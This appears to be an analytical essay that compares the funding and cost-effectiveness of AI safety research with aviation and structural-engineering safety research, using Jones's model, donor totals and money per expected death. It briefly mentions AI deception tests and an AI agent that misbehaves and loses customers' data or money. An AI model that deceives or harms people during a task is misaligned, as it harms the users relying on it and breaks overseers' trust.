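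The collision-avoidance system still needed work after aircraft began carrying it. In 2002, two aircraft with working systems collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the system's. The system also does not issue instructions to climb or descend very close to the ground, so it could not give one to the airliner's crew before the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport.

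In Jones's baseline, the danger arrives in ten years, so a 37-year delay would make AI safety research useless. AI methods can spread much faster than that because they are mostly software and only a few companies build the leading models. OpenAI published results from the test inspired by the Hugging Face attack less than two months after the attack. But a method that spreads quickly may still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

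### Removable risk in Jones's model

Jones writes that large budgets could be justified "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". He models effectiveness with two numbers: the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and how much of that share spending a year's GDP would remove. If current methods fail on stronger systems, or developers ignore the tests, money can remove only a small share of the risk. If the field has too few people, money may in principle be able to remove much of the risk, but each dollar removes little of it.

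The table shows what the return on the first dollar would be under different views. Apart from the baseline, the inputs are illustrations, not Jones's estimates. In the last column, people bear the cost of all ten years of spending, and every life in the world counts equally.

| View of the research | Share of risk money can remove | Part of that share a year's GDP removes | Return by Jones's formula | Return after both changes |
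|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods mostly fail on stronger systems | 5% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Too few people can use the money | 50% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Jones's baseline | 50% | 50% | 4.2 | 10 |
| Automated research works and developers act on it | 80% | 80% | 16 | 37 |

The return under the most hopeful view is more than 100 times the return under the least hopeful one, although all four views start from the same 1 per cent risk. If safety research adds more risk by speeding up AI than it removes, the return is negative. Jones's model leaves out this case because spending in the model never raises the risk.

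Jones designed the model for budgets measured in percentages of GDP, so it may not accurately predict the effect of another $1 billion. On his baseline curve, $1 billion removes about 1/87,000 of the risk. If we count only American lives, use his value of $10 million each, and apply no discounting, the spending would break even if it removed 1/33,000 of the risk and return about $33 per dollar if it removed 1/1,000.

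Test results don't translate directly into a fraction of risk removed. Closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception tests does not remove 85 per cent of the danger from deceptive AI, let alone of the whole risk. A reasonable estimate of the fraction could be above 1/33,000 if even a little of that improvement carries over to dangerous systems, but close to zero if those systems fail in ways nobody has thought to test.

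## How much money each field already receives

The effect of another $1 billion also depends on how much money a field already has. For years, supporters of AI safety research could point out that almost nobody funded it, and the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017. In 2026, the field's main donors expected to give well over $1 billion, at least four times what Congress gave the FAA's main research account.

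### AI safety

Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its money and time, gave AI safety about $40 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million in 2023, and four large funders together gave roughly $500 million in 2025. These totals don't cover exactly the same things, but growth from $9 million in 2017 to $500 million in 2025 means funding doubled about every 17 months.

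If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, a dollar given to AI safety in 2025 did about 1/55 as much good as a dollar given in 2017. In 2016, 80,000 Hours reported that AI safety had a thousandfold advantage over health work. On the same assumption about returns, raising the annual budget from $9 million to $1.2 billion would by itself shrink that advantage to less than eightfold. The real fall may be smaller, because researchers' estimates of the danger have risen since 2016.

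| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351–400 million | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments, which grantees may spend over several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million | About $177 million in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess at AI safety's share of $1 billion in planned grants |
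| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | Up to $100 million | A ceiling that includes work on the welfare of AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Its stated plan |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so most of its total is their money. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its work on "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

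The 2026 total for AI safety is between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. The lower figure includes only Coefficient Giving's forecast, Longview's figure for the first half of the year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's minimum. Both figures overstate research spending, because these funders also pay for training courses, policy work and events. The totals may also count some money twice when one funder gives to another. In 2022, for example, about 40 per cent of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, came from Open Philanthropy. PierreChuzeville uses a stricter definition of AI safety and puts the 2025 total at $220 million.

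Governments add less. The UK AI Security Institute has had about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year for research, grants and model testing. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024.

AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. A rough calculation for the early 2020s suggests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent $32 million a year. It assumes they had between 25 and 95 safety researchers in total, each costing about twice their salary. The figure must be much higher now. If the leading companies together employed 500 such people at $1 million each, including computing, they would spend as much as the four large funders gave in 2025.

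AI companies' spending on safety would be hard even for an insider to count, because work such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests both protects the public and makes the model easier to sell. Companies' promises are not a reliable guide to their spending either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

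### Aviation

The FAA's main research account has $290 million for 2026, $10 million more than in 2025. AAAE reports that Congress reserved $40 million of that for developing the aviation workforce, which leaves $250 million for research.

For 2027 the administration requested $165 million, a cut of 43 per cent, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. The request would still fund research on fire, engines and human error, and it includes $15.7 million for drones and $10 million towards ending the use of leaded fuel. The House bill would provide $230 million, according to AAAE. The Senate committee released its bill on 16 November, and MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Push FAA to Accelerate Air Traffic Control Modernization* reports that it would raise the separate account for facilities and equipment by $500 million, to $4.5 billion.

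At the beginning of December 2026, Congress had not yet settled federal spending for 2027. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that a stopgap law was keeping spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. The House had passed three of the twelve spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) quotes a Republican senator who expected another stopgap to last until February or March. The 2026 figure is therefore still the best estimate of current spending, and the final amount for 2027 may depend on the Democrats who take control of Congress in January.

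The FAA received over $500 million across its three research accounts in 2024, and over $3 billion between 2019 and 2024, according to GAO. Two of these accounts pay for work on air traffic technology and airports, much of which aims to reduce delays or increase capacity. In 2026 they included $41.8 million for airport technology, $6 million of it for research on runway and taxiway surfaces.

NASA has spent about $935 million a year on aeronautics since 2023. Most of this goes to new aircraft technology, such as quieter supersonic flight and more efficient engines, and roughly $150 million goes to a programme on airspace operations and safety. The European Union, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and industry have planned to spend about €1.6 billion over ten years on SESAR, a programme to modernise air traffic control. Europe's other large aviation programme, Clean Aviation, focuses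 on emissions, so it shouldn't be counted as safety research.

### Civil engineering

Research on structures has no single budget. The US earthquake programme divides its work among four agencies. For each year from 2019 to 2023, Congress authorised $83.4 million for the US Geological Survey, $54 million for the National Science Foundation, $8.8 million for the Federal Emergency Management Agency and $5.9 million for NIST. More than half of the annual total of about $152 million was for the Geological Survey, which monitors earthquakes and maps the hazard. NIST, which leads the programme and studies how buildings perform, had the smallest share.

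The 2021 infrastructure law provided $147 million a year until 2026 for highway research on topics from traffic flow to bridges. The Department of Transportation also has a research office that covers all forms of transport, and Skinner puts its 2026 budget at $74.47 million. The draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026) would give the office $66 million in 2027, including at least $10 million for research on the durability of bridges and other infrastructure.

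| Annual money | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety donors, 2026 | $1.2–1.7 billion expected | Research, training, policy and events worldwide |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $90 million | Tests, research, grants and staff |
| AI companies' safety work | Unpublished | Research, tests and some product development |
| FAA main research account, 2026 | $290 million | At least 70% safety by law, plus $40 million for the workforce |
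| All FAA research, 2024 | Over $500 million | The main account, air traffic technology and airports |
| NASA aeronautics | About $935 million | Mostly new aircraft technology |
| SESAR | About €160 million | Air traffic control, including industry's share |
| US earthquake programme, 2019–2023 | $152 million authorised | Monitoring, research and advice on building codes |
| US highway research, 2022–2026 | $147 million | All highway research, not only safety |

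### Which field is more neglected

AI safety is no longer the smaller field by total funding. In 2019, the FAA's main research account was almost five times as large as effective altruists' giving to AI safety. In 2026, their giving was four to six times as large as the account. Even if only half of that giving paid for research, that half would exceed the FAA's entire research spending in 2024. Adding all of NASA's aeronautics work and SESAR would bring aviation to about $1.6 billion, level with AI safety, but that total would include a lot of research that has little to do with safety. Federal funding for earthquakes, highways and general transport research is about $370 million, so structural research now looks more neglected than AI safety by this measure.

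Counting private spending could reverse the order again. Boeing alone spent $3.8 billion on research and development in 2024, and part of that went into showing that its aircraft were safe. Nobody can say how large that part was or compare it with AI companies' unpublished spending on safety.

A larger industry may also need more safety research, but which field looks more neglected relative to its industry depends on how the industry's size is measured. Lashkari put US investment in AI at about 1 per cent of GDP, or $300 billion a year, so AI safety donors give roughly half a per cent as much as companies invest. The FAA's $500 million is about 7 per cent of what Boeing and Airbus together spend on research and development, which makes AI safety look about 14 times as neglected as aviation. But the same $500 million is only 0.05 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that the world's airlines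 take in each year, which would make aviation ten times as neglected as AI safety. Neither comparison is quite fair, since most investment in AI pays for data centres, while an airline's income pays mainly for fuel, staff and aircraft.

Money per expected death is more informative because it accounts for the size of the problem. The next table uses $1.5 billion for AI safety and spreads each risk estimate evenly over time. For example, experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. That is about 0.04 per cent a year, or roughly 3.2 million expected deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion.

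| Danger | Research money a year | Expected deaths a year | Money per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial flights | $500 million | 198 | $2.5 million |
| Earthquakes | $152 million | 37,000 | $4,100 |
| AI, at the experts' 3% by 2100 | $1.5 billion | 3.2 million | $470 |
| AI, at the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 | $1.5 billion | 400,000 | $3,750 |
| AI, at one in a million per century | $1.5 billion | 82 | $18 million |

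AI safety receives far less money per expected death than aviation under either of the tournament's estimates. Aviation would receive less only if the risk from AI were below about 1 in 140,000 a century, and believing a figure that low would require great confidence in an argument for it. If the superforecasters are right, AI safety and earthquake research receive about the same amount per expected death. The earthquake figure is too low, however, because it divides American spending by deaths worldwide and leaves out other countries' programmes, including Japan's large one.

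The figure for flights leaves out the deaths that might occur if aviation research stopped. The table also does not show how many deaths the next dollar would prevent, because it leaves out tractability.

### When a small budget misleads

Returns in a neglected field may rise with early funding before they fall, although the argument for funding such fields depends on returns falling from the start. The median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund has been about $25,000, which can support a person for a few months but can't pay for training and testing a large model. Forty such grants might achieve less than a single grant of $1 million. This was a concern when the entire field had $9 million. It matters much less now, except in new branches of the field, and funders can address it by making larger grants or pooling their money. Starting a project in aviation doesn't take an enormous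 sum either. In 2024 the FAA's main research account supported 417 projects, at an average of about $670,000 each.

A field can also be small because well-informed people judged it unpromising. Suppose a field is equally likely to be promising or hopeless. Funders who examine it carefully turn down hopeless fields 90 per cent of the time and promising ones 60 per cent of the time, since they can't pay for everything. One rejection then lowers the chance that the field is promising from 50 to 40 per cent. That reduction is small compared with the tenfold advantage that a field with a tenth of the money has under logarithmic returns. But ten independent rejections lower the chance to less than 2 per cent, which more than cancels the advantage.

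Much of the money for AI safety still comes from people who were convinced before chatbots became popular, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving. Few other large donors have joined them despite years of headlines, which sceptics can treat as evidence that the case for funding the field is weak. The reply is that most foundations have never examined AI safety, and many have charters that limit them to a region, a disease or a school, so their absence isn't a considered rejection. Those that did examine it tend to read the same few arguments and talk to one another, so ten refusals might amount to only two or three independent judgements. A funder who has studied the research directly should rely on that study more than on other funders' decisions.

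### Who would pay anyway

Companies have financial reasons to pay for safety. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and an AI company may lose business customers if its agent misbehaves and loses their data or money. If companies would do the research anyway, a donor who funds it only saves them the expense.

This objection works best for failures that customers notice and can trace to the company responsible, and it works badly for a catastrophe because the most a company's owners can lose is the company. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and could lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The expected value of its owners' investment would rise by about $1 billion. At $10 million per life, Americans as a whole would gain about $3.3 trillion. The company therefore has about 1/3,300 of the public's incentive. The owners would also like to stay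 alive, but that adds only the value of their own lives.

Companies also have little reason to pay for knowledge that rivals can use for free. Boeing, for example, gains only part of the benefit from a study of icing or wake turbulence, and airlines and other manufacturers gain the rest. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents hundreds of US manufacturers and suppliers, asked Congress to increase FAA funding for 2027 and to set minimum amounts for several accounts, including research. The request is only weak evidence that companies lack reason to fund this work themselves, because any industry would rather have taxpayers pay. A donor to either field does best by funding research that many companies would use but no single company would buy, such as public tests of several developers' models.

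A grant can also displace other donors' money. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a research group that would otherwise have received $6 million from someone else. The group is only $4 million better off, but the other donor still has $6 million to spend. If that money goes to a project 80 per cent as good, the foundation's grant has done 88 per cent of the good it appeared to do. If the other donor spends it on something useless, the figure is 40 per cent. Displacement therefore matters little when all the donors care about the same thing, but a lot when a grant lets a company move its own money from safety to making its models more capable.

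A gift can also give legislators an excuse to leave a budget cut in place. The administration's 2027 request cut the FAA's research account, and the House bill restored $65 million of that cut. A donor who offered the same amount after seeing the request could have made the House less likely to act. Requests are also a poor guide to what Congress will do. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the administration asked for $18.8 billion for NASA and the House committee approved $24.4 billion, after Congress had rejected a similar cut the year before. A donor should usually wait for the final budget before trying to fill a gap.

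If the cut goes through, the FAA's account will fall from $290 million to $165 million. Assuming logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then be worth about 1.8 times as much. That difference matters to a donor choosing between two aviation projects, but it is too small to matter to anyone who thinks an extra dollar is a thousand times more valuable in one field than in the other.

Grants sometimes attract other money instead of displacing it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) planned a $20 million joint programme with Open Philanthropy, which would pay $5 million of the total. If the NSF would not have started the programme alone, each donated dollar brought in three public dollars. The public money presumably came from other research, so the gain is smaller than that ratio suggests.

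Well-funded fields can also contain neglected work. Skinner reports that Congress set aside $9.6 million of a $32 million transport research budget in 2026 for projects that its members had picked. The Senate's draft for 2027 directs its $10 million for durable bridges and infrastructure to a university in the north-eastern United States with experience of composite materials and very large 3D printers, a description that few universities could meet. Nobody chose this research by comparing it with cheaper ways to inspect old concrete, though it may be excellent. A structural engineer who knows what such budgets don't fund might find a project as neglected as anything in AI safety.

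### Money from AI companies

The largest future change in AI safety funding may come from the wealth of the AI companies' owners. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, the money available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays level each year until 2035. Anthropic's founders would provide about $3.7 billion a year and the OpenAI Foundation about $3.2 billion. If the founders' stake in Anthropic were one percentage point larger or smaller, the total would change by $326 million a year, more than the FAA's whole research account.

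Spending all of that would considerably lower the value of the next dollar. Using the scenario's own figure for 2027 as the baseline, a dollar in 2028 would do about 6 per cent as much good as a dollar in 2027. This exaggerates the fall, because donors already expected to give far more in 2026 than the scenario's figure for 2027. With a baseline of $1.5 billion instead, the next dollar would do about 22 per cent as much good as it does now.

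The money may never arrive, because both sources depend on the share prices of AI companies and would probably shrink together if investors lost confidence. If the money has an even chance of arriving, and the field's funding otherwise stays at $1.5 billion, a dollar spent in 2028 would do on average about 61 per cent as much good as a dollar spent now. This gives donors who favour AI safety a reason to give soon, especially to train people who can use the later money well.

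If the money does arrive faster than the field can use it, an outside donor's contribution may sit unspent for a while. It would be more useful for work that the new donors are badly placed to support. People whose fortunes depend on Anthropic and OpenAI may not be the best sponsors of research showing that those companies' models are unsafe. Even if they funded it without interfering, the public might not trust the results.

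Aviation and structural research would receive little of this wealth, so the inflow would cut AI safety's advantage over them to roughly a fifth. A funder who thinks the next dollar now does three times as much good in AI safety should then switch to the established fields. One who thinks it does 1,000 times as much good would have no reason to switch, because the next dollar would still do about 200 times as much good in AI safety.
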